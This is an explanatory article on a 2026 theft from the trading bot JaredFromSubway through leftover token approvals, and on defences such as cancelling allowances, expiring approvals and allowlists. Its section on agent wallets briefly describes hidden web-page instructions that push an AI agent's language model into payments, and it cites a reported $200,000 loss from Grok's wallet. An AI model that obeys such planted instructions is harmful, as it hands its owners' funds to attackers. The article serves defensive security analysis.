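Each company's diagnosis also suits what it sells. BlockSec offers code audits, which look for bugs. Blockaid offers a service that checks transactions before a bot signs them. It argues that checking only the contract misses this kind of attack, because an approval is valid no matter who receives it.

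These sources disagree less than their labels suggest. Blockaid's own report describes approvals that stayed open after the trades, the same fault that BlockSec and CertiK identified. Yang and colleagues use "phishing" for the lure, an attractive trade that brings the bot into contact with a malicious contract, and "asset management vulnerability" for the flaw that then lets the attacker take the tokens. Each attack they describe needed both the lure and the flaw.

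### How the attack compares with other thefts

In ordinary approval phishing, the attacker tricks a person into signing a permission that lets the attacker move the person's tokens. The victim's private key stays secret, and the token contract works correctly. Microsoft's *Ice phishing on the blockchain* (2022) explained the method to a general audience, using an attack on the crypto project Badger DAO as its example.

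Such thefts are common, and most are small. Check Point Research's *Inferno Drainer Reloaded* estimated that more than 30,000 victims of one wallet-draining service, whose customers run their own phishing campaigns, lost over $9 million in six months, or roughly $300 each. JaredFromSubway lost about 25,000 times that average.

A few individuals have lost far more. The Block's *$35 million worth of tokens drained from a crypto whale in phishing attack* (2024) describes a wealthy trader who lost 15,079 fwDETH, a wrapper token for a form of staked ether. The trader had signed a "permit", a message that gives an approval without the owner sending a transaction, and the attacker used it to take the tokens. The attacker probably received less than $35 million, because the price fell sharply as they sold.

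The JaredFromSubway attack resembles these thefts in what the victim authorised. But a phishing victim usually misunderstands the request, and can avoid the next one by reading more carefully. The bot's program wrote its own approvals, for amounts that matched its trades, and will repeat the mistake until somebody changes the code.

An ordinary contract bug doesn't require the victim to sign anything new. On 18 June 2026, two days before the JaredFromSubway theft, an attacker took about $2.2 million from Aztec, a system for private payments on Ethereum. Users withdraw money by proving cryptographically that they own a deposit, without revealing which one. According to BlockSec, the program that defined a valid proof used a fingerprint of the deposit records in two places but didn't require them to match. The attacker used a fingerprint of invented records to prove ownership, and supplied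 the real fingerprint when the contract checked that the records were genuine.

The repair required adding one missing condition to the deployed system. Aztec's developers had already removed the faulty component from their source code, but the contract on the blockchain still accepted its proofs.

BlockSec also contrasts the June attack with a more common kind of approval theft, in which people approve a contract they have good reason to trust and an attacker exploits a flaw in it to spend the approved tokens. JaredFromSubway approved wrapper contracts that the attackers had written to take its money, so they didn't need to find a flaw in them.

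In price manipulation, the attacker distorts a price that a contract relies on. They might, for example, buy a thinly traded token to push up its price, then use it as collateral for a loan they don't intend to repay. In 2022, Avraham Eisenberg used a scheme of this general type to take money from the trading platform Mango Markets. IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial* puts the amount at $110 million. The JaredFromSubway attackers also set prices, but the bot profited from trading at those prices and lost its money through the approvals.

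| | Approval phishing of a person | Ordinary contract bug | Price manipulation | JaredFromSubway, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the deception | A person | Often nobody; the contract accepts an input that it should reject | A contract that relies on a market price | The bot's rule for choosing trades |
| What the victim authorises | An approval for the attacker | Nothing new | A loan or trade at a distorted price | Approvals for the attackers' wrappers |
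| Did the code do what its author intended? | Yes | No | It followed the formula, but with a misleading price | It made the intended trades, but also left approvals open |
| Would an audit find the fault? | No, because the code has no fault | Often | Often, if the auditor examines the source of the price | Probably the leftover approvals, but not the bait |
| What repair ends it? | No change to the token contract; the person must refuse or cancel the approval | Correct the deployed code | Use a price that is expensive to distort | Cancel leftover approvals within the trade, which ends this theft but not other bait |

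The entry on intention is partly a guess, because the operator hasn't published the code. BlockSec and CertiK infer that the programmer assumed a wrapper would always use up its approval. If so, the program ran as written but the assumption was wrong, which programmers would still call a design bug.

An auditor could have found the flaw in the contract by looking at each place where the contract gives an approval and checking what happens to the unused part of the approval. The attackers built the market they used as bait in 2026, after the operator had deployed the contract in 2024, so an audit before deployment couldn't have found it.

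Automated tools are less reliable than a careful reader. Yang and colleagues found that Mythril, an established tool for finding contract bugs, rated the flaw behind the Destroyer Inu theft as low risk. It detected the weak check on who had started the transaction but missed that a stranger could exploit it to take the bot's tokens. Mythril also flagged 576 of the study's 6,554 bot contracts, but the researchers could trigger the suspicious call in only 83 of those. An operator who relied on it would have had many false alarms to investigate.

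### Removing one part of the attack at a time

If JaredFromSubway had cancelled each leftover approval before its trade ended, the June attackers would have paid for the bait, called their 66 wrappers and collected nothing. This strongly supports reading the theft as a contract bug. It also suggests that Blockaid's argument about contract checks is too broad, since the bot's own contract could have read the remaining allowance and set it to zero.

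Removing the bait would also have prevented the theft. The same faulty contract could trade safely with honest wrappers, because an honest wrapper either takes the full approved amount or leaves the rest untouched. The attackers needed both the fault and the bait, so this test can't single out either as the real cause.

Earlier traps are more useful here because they used the same lure to exploit different faults. The Salmonella token took bots' ether by delivering only a tenth of the tokens they bought. It didn't use a leftover allowance, so cancelling approvals would not have helped. The bots would have kept their ether if they had made the purchase conditional on a successful sale.

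To stop the attacks that Yang and colleagues found, the bot's contract needed to verify which address was calling it. The malicious token called the contract during the trade and made it send its tokens away, so cancelling approvals at the end would have been too late.

The fix that would have prevented the $7.5 million loss in June 2026 would therefore not have stopped either of these earlier thefts. "Improper approval management" accurately describes JaredFromSubway's mistake, but the term is too narrow for the wider problem.

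### The confused deputy

Computer scientists have an older name for part of this problem. In 1988, Norm Hardy described the "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. His example was a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) on a machine shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write to the system directory where it kept its usage statistics, and that directory also contained the billing records.

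Customers could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file, which they had no permission to change. The compiler had permission for an unrelated reason, and it used that permission to follow the customer's instruction, overwriting the billing records.

The attacks in Yang and colleagues' study fit this description closely. A bot's contract has authority over its owner's tokens and is supposed to use it only on the owner's orders. When a malicious token called the contract in the middle of a trade, the contract checked that the owner had started the transaction and then, like the compiler, used the owner's authority to carry out the token's request.

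The June attack fits less well. The attackers supplied the address of a wrapper, much as Hardy's customer supplied the name of a file, and the bot used its authority on the contract at that address. But Hardy's compiler did the damage itself, without giving the customer any power over the billing file, whereas JaredFromSubway gave the attackers permissions that they later used without involving the bot.

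Hardy's remedy also works better against one attack than the other. He argued that a request should carry its own authority, so a customer who names a file must also supply the right to write to it. A bot's contract can apply a similar principle by paying only the pool it has chosen to trade with. In June, however, the bot had a legitimate reason to give the wrapper permission to collect a deposit. The permission caused harm because it remained after the trade.

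Salmonella hardly fits the confused deputy pattern. The bots spent their own money on their own trades and received less than they had calculated, which is closer to a dishonest sale. The pattern explains why one group of attacks worked, but it doesn't describe all bait trades well.

### A trap that didn't need a fault in the bot's contract

The rogue validator's attack on sandwich bots in April 2023 is harder to explain as a bug in the bots, because the main fault was in software between the bots and the blockchain. Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, ran the validator and made about $25 million in 12 seconds. Someone who prefers the bug reading could still explain the other cases as several different bugs, each with its own repair.

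Shortly before their validator's turn to add a block, the brothers sent eight bait transactions that looked profitable to sandwich, according to BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum*, a German report on the case. Several bots prepared sandwich trades around them.

An intermediary called a relay normally withholds a block's contents from a validator until the validator has signed a commitment to publish the block unchanged. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case*, which summarises CoinDesk's reporting, says the brothers' validator signed a commitment with two important fields set to zero. That made the block invalid, but the relay didn't check those fields and released the contents anyway.

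BTC-ECHO explains that the wider network rejected the invalid block, so the brothers could submit another. In the new block, they kept the bots' purchases but replaced their own bait orders with large sales of the same tokens. The bots' purchases raised the price, the brothers sold at the higher price, and the bots were left with nearly worthless tokens. The brothers' validator paid a penalty of about 1 ETH.

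These accounts don't describe any flaw in the bots' contracts. A last-moment check on the purchase would probably have passed, since the purchase went ahead on the expected terms and the loss came afterwards. The operators could have reduced their losses by putting less money into obscure tokens, but stopping the attack required a fix to the relay, which they didn't control.

The JaredFromSubway case shows that auditing a bot's contract isn't enough, because the bot acts on an opportunity that a stranger has prepared, and a fault anywhere between its calculation and the final settlement can turn that opportunity into a loss. Blockaid is right that this differs from an ordinary bug in the victim's contract, even though JaredFromSubway had one. Because of that bug, the case doesn't show that bait alone is enough to rob a well-built bot.

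### Whether deceiving a bot is fraud

The April 2023 attack also led to the first US criminal case about MEV, in which a federal indictment in May 2024 accused the brothers of fraud. Protos' *Code is Law* lists four charges: wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to receive stolen property.

Wire fraud in the United States requires a material falsehood, meaning a false statement or other misrepresentation capable of influencing the person who receives it. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Neder v. United States* (1999). The prosecution therefore had to identify something false that the brothers had communicated and show that it was material, not just that they had planned to take other people's money.

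Prosecutors called the scheme a bait-and-switch and said the brothers had spent months planning it. IBTimes UK quotes one prosecutor telling the jury that "you can't tell a lie and deceive people to get their money", whether by phone or on Ethereum. The defence answered that the brothers had outsmarted other traders in a risky, unregulated market. Mondaq's *From MIT To Federal Trial* reports that the defence had earlier moved to dismiss the charges, arguing that Ethereum's rules allowed MEV and that the brothers had acted within them.

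The trial ended without a verdict on 7 November 2025, after three days of deliberation. One juror later said the jury had struggled to find the right legal standard.

On 16 November 2026, the trial judge, Jessica Clarke, acquitted both brothers. She ruled that the evidence could not support the charges because prosecutors hadn't proved that the brothers made any material misrepresentation. According to *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, she also found that there were no rules against this conduct, as there might be in a regulated market.

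Clarke's reasoning about the bait applies most directly to other trading bots. The bots' operators had counted on profiting from pending orders, but she found that a pending order in the public queue is no promise that the order will enter a block or that bots will get a chance to profit from it. BTC-ECHO reports that she also observed that no trader who sends an order to the queue would agree to become the victim of a sandwich trade.

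Her reasoning about the false signature is less intuitive. The two zeros were untrue, and the relay released the block's contents after receiving them. But the relay never checked those fields, so it would have released the contents even if the values had been correct. She reasoned that the falsehood wasn't material because it didn't affect what the relay did. On this view, the missing check that made the relay easy to exploit also helped to defeat the fraud charge.

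Clarke didn't approve of what the brothers had done. BTC-ECHO reports that she thought they had concealed their plans and possibly defeated the purpose of the relay software, but that even contemptible behaviour isn't fraud without the kind of deception the law requires. She said the question was not whether their conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes", and she described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

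As reported, the ruling depended on what the brothers had represented and whether it made a difference. It doesn't establish that nobody can defraud a program. A false message that a bot reads and acts on could lead to a different result, particularly if the bot's owner had a good reason to rely on the message.

The June 2026 attackers might have more difficulty with this test than the Peraire-Buenos did. They gave their tokens the names of real ones, such as "USD Coin", which is closer to a false statement than a pending order is. Blockaid says they did this to make the bot treat the tokens as genuine. If the bot used a token's name to decide whether to trade, a prosecutor could argue that the name was material. If it relied only on reserves and simulated profits, the false name might have had no more effect than the zeros that the relay ignored. The bot's code would help settle this, but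 the operator has kept it private.

A prosecutor could also argue that presenting a contract as a wrapper implies that it will only collect a deposit. The attackers could reply that their code was public and did what it was written to do. Clarke's decision doesn't settle that argument, because her case didn't involve fake wrappers. It is a trial court ruling, so it doesn't bind other judges, and prosecutors could bring different charges.

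Another case gives some support to the attackers' side. In May 2025, a federal judge overturned Eisenberg's wire-fraud conviction over the Mango Markets scheme, and Protos reports that Clarke compared the two cases. Crypto lawyers welcomed Clarke's decision. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a group that lobbies for cryptocurrency users and developers, had worried that the prosecution's "honest validator" theory would let the government impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum.

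These rulings make US fraud law an uncertain protection for a bot's operator. A prosecutor would have to find the attackers, identify a false statement among their transactions, and show that it influenced the bot. To show that influence, the prosecutor may need the operator to disclose how the bot makes decisions, which could help future attackers.

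## Defences that limit what an approval can cost

An operator who can't count on fraud law to recover stolen tokens has to limit how much a thief can take. Several measures do this even if the bot fails to detect the trap. The most familiar is to approve only the amount a trade needs, but this would not have saved any of the $7.5 million JaredFromSubway lost, whereas a cheap check inside each trade would have saved all of it.

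### Exact approvals and caps

People often approve a contract to spend far more than they mean to use, so that they don't have to pay for a new approval each time. The excess stays at risk even if the contract isn't malicious, because somebody may later find a flaw in it. Ruaro, Gritti and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Approve Once, Regret Forever* that thieves have taken more than $65 million since 2020 through one class of flaw, which lets an outsider direct an approved contract to move its users' tokens. They analysed 424,676 contracts that had received approvals and built working attacks on 410 of them.

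An exact approval covers only the tokens a transaction needs, so no allowance is left over afterwards. In an example from the same study, a user approves a lending contract for 100 tokens and then lends 10. If she had approved only 10, the other 90 would have been safe.

But an exact amount is no help if the spender deliberately doesn't collect it. JaredFromSubway's approvals already matched its trades, but many of them were open at once. If a bot holds a balance *B* of some token and has given allowances A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ to *n* malicious spenders, together they can take

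min(B, A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ).

In June, the 16 WETH allowances of about 92.16 each that The Block reports add up to the roughly 1,475 WETH taken.

A cap on each spender's allowance only makes the attacker use more spenders. With a limit of 10 WETH, the attackers would have needed 148 wrappers for WETH instead of 16. They had already deployed 131 fake tokens, so making more would have been easy. Blockaid found six approvals in the last bait trade, and at that rate the bot would have approved all 148 wrappers in about 25 transactions.

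A cap on the sum of the bot's allowances would have worked better, but ERC-20 has no function that returns that sum. Each token contract records a separate allowance for every pair of owner and spender, so the bot has to add them up itself. Even if an off-chain program had done this after every block and stopped trading once the total passed 100 WETH, the bot could still have lost much more than that. The six approvals in the last bait trade totalled about 553 WETH ($960,000), and the program would have counted them only after the trade.

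An honest wrapper uses up its approval immediately, so the total approved between trades should be zero. The bot's contract can enforce this by checking only the spenders it has just approved, which avoids the extra storage needed to keep a running total.

### Cancelling the remainder within the trade

BlockSec recommends that after the bot's contract approves the wrapper and makes the deposit, it checks the token contract to see how much the wrapper may still take. If the amount isn't zero, the bot's contract sets the approval to zero before it continues.

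An owner checks and cancels an allowance by calling the real token's contract, so a fake wrapper can't change the allowance that the WETH contract reports or block the cancellation. As Ruaro and colleagues point out, an owner can revoke an approval without the spender's cooperation.

The contract could instead abort the whole trade when it finds an unused allowance. That would also undo the approval, but it would block some legitimate trades. A trader who asks an exchange for a fixed amount of one token may not know exactly how much of the other token the exchange will collect, and so may approve too much. Cancelling only the unused allowance lets those trades go through. BlockSec considers an allowance left unused after a seemingly successful trade a strong sign of a malicious token, so the bot could then refuse to deal with that spender again.

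The check has to run on the blockchain, as part of the trade. A check in the bot's own contract runs after the attackers' transaction marks the block, so it reads the real allowance. A simulation run before that transaction would have shown the allowance returning to zero.

A separate program that cancelled leftover approvals after each block would probably have prevented most of the June loss, because the attackers waited about six blocks between the last bait trade and the sweep. But they were already paying block builders to position their transactions, so they could have paid to place the sweep directly behind a bait trade, before the program could react.

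Adding the check doesn't cancel approvals the bot gave earlier. The operator has to cancel those separately or move the money to a new contract, since an allowance applies only to the address that gave it.

### What the check costs in gas

Ethereum charges a high fee for writing to an empty storage slot, but refunds most of it if the same transaction empties the slot again. *Temporary ERC-20 approvals* (2024), from USDC issuer Circle, estimates the storage costs of giving an approval, using part of it and cancelling the rest.

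| Step | Gas |
|---|---:|
| Write the new allowance | 20,000 |
| Access the storage slot for the first time | 2,100 |
| Read the allowance, reduce it, then set it to zero | 300 |
| Refund for returning the slot to zero | −19,900 |
| Net cost | 2,500 |

The bot may not get the full refund, because Ethereum limits refunds to a fifth of the gas a transaction uses. The transaction must use at least 99,500 gas to get back 19,900, and a route through a wrapper and several pools will usually use more than that. Ethereum's *test maximum gas refund* still applies this limit under Osaka, part of the December 2025 upgrade.

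The bot gets this refund when an honest wrapper collects the full deposit, which returns the allowance to zero, but loses it if a wrapper leaves the allowance open. Cancelling the allowance costs 100 gas for the write and perhaps 2,000 for the call and its log entry, but it recovers up to 19,900. JaredFromSubway could therefore have saved more than 17,000 gas, or about 30 cents at 10 gwei per gas, by cancelling each leftover allowance.

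In an honest trade, the bot pays for the check and gains nothing. Reading the allowance again costs 100 gas, and the call around it might bring the total to 500. At 10,000 such trades a month, the checks cost 0.05 ETH, or about $87, so the June loss would have covered some 7,000 years of them.

Yang's post *MEV Is a Trap and the Smartest Bots Are the Prey* attributes the weak access checks in many bots to gas costs. Gas is a poor explanation for JaredFromSubway's missing check, though, because the bot needed it only when giving an approval, and BlockSec found that most of its trades didn't require an approval. The programmer more likely never considered a wrapper that would refuse its payment.

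These prices will change with Glamsterdam, Ethereum's next upgrade. Developers had not set a date for the main network by late November, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). In *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date*, CryptoPotato expects the main-network upgrade in late January or early February.

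The Glamsterdam upgrade will raise the price of creating and accessing stored data (Ethereum Foundation, *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers*, 2026). Ethereum's draft refund rules still return the charge for a write that the same transaction undoes, so cancelling an allowance should remain cheaper than leaving it open. The Foundation also warns that contracts with fixed gas limits may fail, so an operator who adds the check now should allow for it to need more gas later.

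### Approvals with an expiry date

An operator can also give approvals that expire automatically. Permit2, a Uniswap contract, adds this feature to tokens that lack it. The owner first gives Permit2 an ordinary approval, commonly for an unlimited amount, according to Uniswap's *Permit2 Overview*. Permit2 then records how much each spender may take and until when. When a spender requests tokens, Permit2 checks the expiry time before moving them.

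How much this would have helped in June depends on the expiry time. CertiK puts the start of the build-up of open approvals at 54 minutes before the sweep, BlockSec at 35 minutes and Protos at about 19.

| Expiry time | Effect on the approvals open in June |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | None would have expired |
| 30 minutes | On BlockSec's dating, only those from the first five minutes would have expired; on Protos' dating, none |
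| 5 minutes | At least the last trade's 553 WETH would have remained open |
| 1 minute | All would probably have expired, the last ones about 12 seconds before the sweep |

The attackers chose when to sweep and could have read the expiry times on the chain. A one-minute limit would have forced them to collect in smaller batches, and the first might have alerted the operator.

Uniswap's *Allowance Transfer* describes a shorter permission, which expires at the current block's timestamp. All transactions in a block share that timestamp, so the permission lasts until the end of the block. An attacker could still exploit it by placing the sweep right after the trade in the same block, but could use only the approvals granted in that block.

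Permit2 also accepts a signature for a single transfer, which leaves no standing allowance once the spender has used it. A malicious wrapper could keep the signature and use it later, up to its deadline, so the operator would have to set that deadline as tightly as the expiry time on an allowance.

Permit2 works with WETH, USDC and USDT because it needs only their ordinary approval function, but the wrapper must be written to collect its payment through Permit2. Lido's wrapper requires an approval on the token itself, so a bot that used only Permit2 could not use it. An attacker could easily write a fake wrapper that supports Permit2.

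The arrangement also puts a lot of trust in Permit2, which may have unlimited access to the owner's tokens. Its code is public and has been independently audited, so it is a much safer spender than a stranger's wrapper. ChainSecurity's *Uniswap Permit2 Audit* describes a "lockdown" function that sets many allowances to zero in one call. This would help an operator who noticed an attack in progress, though Permit2 can't cancel approvals given directly on a token.

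*ERC-8255*, a 2026 proposal for Ethereum, would build expiry dates for approvals into tokens. A commenter who has led the emergency-response group SEAL 911 for three years supported the idea but predicted that projects would choose the longest possible duration to avoid inconveniencing users. The commenter thought approvals limited to one transaction were probably safer, but even harder to get adopted.

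### Approvals that end with the transaction

ERC-7674, by Shape and colleagues, specifies a function for single-transaction approvals called `temporaryApprove`, which takes a spender and an amount. The token contract keeps this allowance in transient storage, which Ethereum has offered since March 2024 and clears at the end of every transaction. The spender collects the tokens with the usual `transferFrom`, so existing wrappers would work without changes.

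Approvals that expire at the end of their transaction would have stopped the June theft even if JaredFromSubway had never checked its allowances. Each unused approval would have disappeared before the attackers' next transaction, including one in the same block. These approvals also use less gas. Circle estimates about 300 gas for storage, against 2,500 for an ordinary approval that the owner cancels.

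A temporary allowance adds to any permanent one instead of replacing it, so a bot that switched to the new function would still have to cancel its old approvals.

The main obstacle is that the token's contract must provide the function. WETH's contract dates from 2017 and its code can't be changed, so the function can't be added. The companies behind USDC and USDT could update or replace their contracts, but neither appears to have announced support. Circle's article argues for temporary approvals but states that it doesn't indicate which features Circle will adopt. JaredFromSubway therefore couldn't have protected its WETH this way, and probably couldn't have protected its dollar tokens either.

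*EIP-3074-Compliant Flash Approvals for a Uniswap's Permit2* (2024) proposed adding single-transaction allowances to Permit2. These would work with WETH, but only for wrappers that collect tokens through Permit2. For now, cancelling the unused part of an allowance gives nearly the same protection with any token and any wrapper.

### Keeping reserves in another contract

JaredFromSubway kept its working capital in the contract that approved the wrappers. An operator could keep its reserves in a separate treasury contract and send the trading contract only what it needs for one trade. The wrappers could then take tokens only from the trading contract, because a token contract records each allowance under the address that called `approve`.

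For an arbitrage that finishes in one transaction, the treasury can lend the principal to the trading contract and cancel the whole transaction unless it gets at least the same amount back. The trading contract holds nothing between trades, so the attackers in June would have had nothing to take when they called their 66 wrappers.

The old allowances would become usable again whenever money returned to the trading contract. A malicious token could try to trigger them during a later trade, but the treasury would be short of its principal and would cancel the transaction, undoing the theft.

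Keeping a small balance in the trading contract is simpler but less safe. If the operator kept 100 WETH there and a program refilled it automatically, the attackers, with 1,474 WETH of open allowances, could take the first 100 and then wait for the next refill. The refill program needs a rule to stop after an unexplained loss.

The treasury must also limit who can request funds and how much it sends. If it fulfilled any request from the trading contract, a malicious token that took control of that contract during a trade could also draw on the reserves. The treasury's repayment rule would catch this only if it covered every token in the treasury.

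This protection costs more than a check on allowances. Each trade needs two extra token transfers and a call to the treasury, which add roughly 12,000 gas, counting storage, calls and log entries. At 10 gwei, that is about 20 cents. A bot that makes $2 a trade can afford it, but one that makes less than a dollar would lose a noticeable share of its profit.

Sandwich trades fit the design less well because the bot buys in one transaction and sells in another. The treasury can't require the return of its WETH before the first transaction ends, since the bot has just spent it on another token. It can still collect whatever WETH the trading contract didn't use, so a malicious contract with an approval can't take the rest of the reserves.

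### Spending limits in agents' wallets

Wallets for AI agents can set limits outside the language model. A common tool is the session key, a secondary key that a smart-contract wallet accepts only under certain conditions, such as before an end date, for particular functions or up to a maximum amount. Hidden instructions in a web page can cause the model to attempt a payment, but they can't raise a limit that the model can't change. Grok's wallet reportedly lost about $200,000 to a single transfer order, and a limit on transfers would have reduced that loss.

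A limit that counted only payments would not have stopped the June attack. An approval moves no tokens, so the wallet would have recorded only a series of small gains. The wallet couldn't have enforced a limit on the sweep either, because a spender can use an allowance without running any code in the victim's wallet.

Ending the session doesn't help either, because approvals stay in the token contract after the key that signed them expires. Some wallets may also hold a standing approval before the agent starts trading. For example, Circle's *How-to* tells developers to give Permit2 a USDC allowance before using one of Circle's transaction services.

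A wallet can count each approval as spending against a daily limit, but this suits agents that trade rarely better than those that trade often. An agent that wraps and redeems the same 1 WETH 100 times a day approves a total of 100 WETH while risking only 1 WETH at a time. A limit low enough to prevent a serious theft would stop it trading early in the day, though an agent that makes a few purchases a day could work comfortably under it.

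Unused approvals also stay open after a daily limit resets, so they accumulate. An agent allowed to approve $1,000 a day could have $30,000 in open allowances after a month. To keep the possible loss to $1,000, the wallet would have to limit the total of all open allowances or cancel any unused allowance after each trade.

Some companies sell a further check that runs after the agent chooses a transaction and before the wallet signs it. Blockaid's Cosigner, for example, compares each transaction with the operator's policy. Blockaid argues that few trading firms apply their own limits consistently, so enforcement should be automatic. A check before signing can reject an approval that is too large, but it can't show whether a wrapper will use the approval when the trade executes, so the operator would still need the on-chain check.

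Nobody appears to have published a test of agents' wallets against the June contracts. Such a test would have to include the final sweep, because a wallet could enforce its limits during every bait trade and still lose its funds afterwards.

### Traps that don't need a leftover approval

None of these measures stops attackers from tricking a bot. An attacker who finds that a bot cancels its approvals can look for a different fault in the same contract. The table compares how three of the measures would have performed against the June attack and the two older kinds of trap.

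| Measure | Leftover approvals, June 2026 | Malicious token that calls the bot's contract | Salmonella token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact approval for each spender | About $7.5 million still at risk | No effect | No effect |
| Cancelling the remainder on the chain | No loss | No effect | No effect |
| Separate treasury with a repayment rule | No loss | No loss in a one-transaction trade, if the treasury covers every token | Principal of the purchase still at risk |

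The treasury's rule can't protect a sandwich bot from a token like Salmonella, because the bot has already bought the token by the time it tries to sell. The bot has to rely on the builder to include both transactions or neither.

The principal can be large. JaredFromSubway committed more than $1.14 million to sandwich Buterin's small swap. A token that passed the bot's simulation and then withheld most of the tokens bought could cost the bot much of such a sum, even if it had no open approvals.

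## Defences that limit whom the agent deals with

An operator can also keep the bot away from malicious contracts altogether. The strictest way is an allowlist, which names the addresses or contract codes the bot may deal with. The bot refuses everything else, so the list protects it even against faults its operator hasn't discovered. But the bot also misses every honest trade that involves an unlisted contract.

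### What an allowlist has to check

An operator can list tokens, the factories that make pools, or the spenders that may receive approvals.

A token list would have stopped the June 2026 theft if the bot had checked every token on the route against it. Checking only the token being approved would not have stopped it, because the bot gave its approvals through the real WETH, USDC and USDT contracts.

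A factory list would have stopped it too, because BlockSec found that the fake pools came from the attackers' own factory. But anyone can open a pool through Uniswap's genuine factory, and nothing in BlockSec's description suggests that the trap would have failed with such pools. Attackers who expected a factory list could probably have got around it easily.

A spender list would have blocked all the approvals to the fake wrappers, and it restricts trading the least. Most of JaredFromSubway's trades didn't need an approval, so the bot could have kept trading new tokens and lost only the routes through unfamiliar wrappers. It would still have been exposed to tokens that attack a bot's contract during the trade, which accounted for 101 of the 104 thefts that Yang and colleagues found. Stopping those attacks requires a token list. The attack through a refund address used ordinary tokens, so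 a complete list must also cover every address that the bot pays.

All these lists must identify contracts by address or code, because anyone can copy a name. The June fakes returned names such as "Wrapped Ether", according to Blockaid, and Martin found others that imitated "ETH" with look-alike characters. *Fake Coin/Token Candidate Identification*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of a fake UNI token called UN1 and advises investors to check the contract address before buying.

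A token's transaction log is also unreliable. *Some tricks used by scam tokens and how to detect them*, a guide on Ethereum's website, examines a token whose log lists a different address as the sender when its owner moves tokens.

The owner of an upgradeable contract can replace the code behind a listed address. Listing a fingerprint of the code protects against direct replacement, but the contract's behaviour can still change. CertiK found that the June attackers switched their wrappers from normal to malicious behaviour by changing a stored setting, without changing the code. Before listing a contract, somebody has to read the code and find out what its owner can change.

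### What an allowlist gives up

Nobody appears to have published the share of bots' profits that comes from new or rarely traded tokens, but the number of trades gives a rough idea. *To Wait or To Probe* follows two tokens, AVNT and MIRROR, that launched on Base in early September 2025. Over four weeks, they appeared in 420,541 arbitrages, 19.3% of all arbitrages on the network and 19.0% of the volume.

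A bot with a fixed list would have missed all of that. But the study singled out this period because the launches had attracted a wave of new bots, so the loss would probably be smaller in an ordinary month. It would also vary from bot to bot. Among the bots that search for trades as their transactions execute, the median longer-lived bot did 2% of its arbitrages in these two tokens, while more than half of the 464 short-lived ones did most of their trading in them.

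Older data from Ethereum suggests that limiting an agent to a short list of established tokens would rule out many trades. *Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum* found wrapped tokens such as WETH in 97% of MEV transactions up to August 2023, but dollar tokens in only 22.9%. Since every trade has at least two tokens, many of the transactions without a dollar token must have included a less established one.

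Sandwich bots have a particular reason to want small pools. Naviglio and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the most that a sandwich can earn. If the trader's order is *v* ETH, the pool holds *E* ETH and the pool's fee is *f*, the maximum gain is about

(v − f·E)² / v,

and there is no gain at all unless *v* is greater than *f·E*. With the usual fee of 0.3%, an order of 1 ETH is worth up to 0.94 ETH to the bot in a pool that holds 10 ETH. In a pool of 300 ETH, the same order is worth about 0.01 ETH, and above 333 ETH it is worth nothing. The formula ignores the minimum that real traders set and the payment to the block builder, so actual gains are much smaller. It still explains why about 90% of the sellable new tokens with at least 100 trades in the study's data had been through a sandwich. An operator who lists only large pools gives up this business.

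For arbitrage, the difference is less clear. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) found that on BNB Smart Chain, most trades based on four major tokens earned close to nothing after fees. But a route that starts from a major token can pass through obscure ones, so this result doesn't measure what a bot with an allowlist would earn. In trading between pools and conventional exchanges, *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* found wider price gaps in thinly traded tokens, but the trades had to be smaller.

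Whether a list is worth the income it forgoes depends on how much the bot can lose to one trap. Suppose unlisted contracts earn a bot $500,000 a year and expose it to a theft of $7.5 million. Avoiding them saves money if such a theft would happen more than once every 15 years on average. If the bot cancels its leftover approvals and keeps its reserves elsewhere, so that it can lose only $100,000 to a trap, it could suffer four thefts a year and still earn more from unlisted contracts than it loses.

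### Waiting for a good record

Many operators will want a compromise between letting the agent trade with any contract and limiting it to listed ones. The simplest is to have the agent wait until a contract reaches a minimum age before trading with it.

JaredFromSubway had no such rule, at least for small trades. A 24-hour minimum would have blocked most of the June wrappers, which were about 20 hours old when they stopped collecting their payments. But the attackers could have got past it by waiting about four more hours, at very little cost, since the first WETH pool held only about $200 of real money.

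Waiting is expensive for the operator because new tokens often trade most heavily at the start. *To Wait or To Probe* counted 396,957 arbitrages involving AVNT in the four weeks of the surge and 120,872 in the following five months. A bot that added AVNT to its list on 5 October would have missed 77% of the combined total.

A minimum number of trades has similar problems. In Naviglio and colleagues' data, 58% of new tokens never reached 60 trades, so even a low threshold excludes most of the market. A threshold does remove many traps, since most honeypots became impossible to sell within their first few trades, and a test sale after that point would reveal the problem. But a longer history doesn't prove that a token is safe, because some traps clearly survived for a long time. Measured at current prices, honeypots held an estimated 94% of the value that buyers had put into new tokens after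 10 trades, and 55% after 1,000. These percentages are rough because the prices were often fictitious.

Attackers can also fake a trading history. *Unraveling the Rug Pull* (Vanunu, Barda and Zaikin, 2023) traced a scammer who mass-produced tokens and simulated trading in them. Relying on another company's listing standards may not help either. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), a study of 34,988 meme tokens, found that some tokens later removed from major price-tracking sites had met the sites' requirements through artificial growth. Their creators then used the publicity to cash out.

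The June attackers' early trades really did pay the bot, so they wouldn't have needed to fake anything to satisfy a rule that trusted a contract after 100 profitable trades. At $2 a trade, satisfying it would have cost them $200 per wrapper, or $12,000 for the 60 wrappers that the bot had approved, and they stole more than 600 times that amount.

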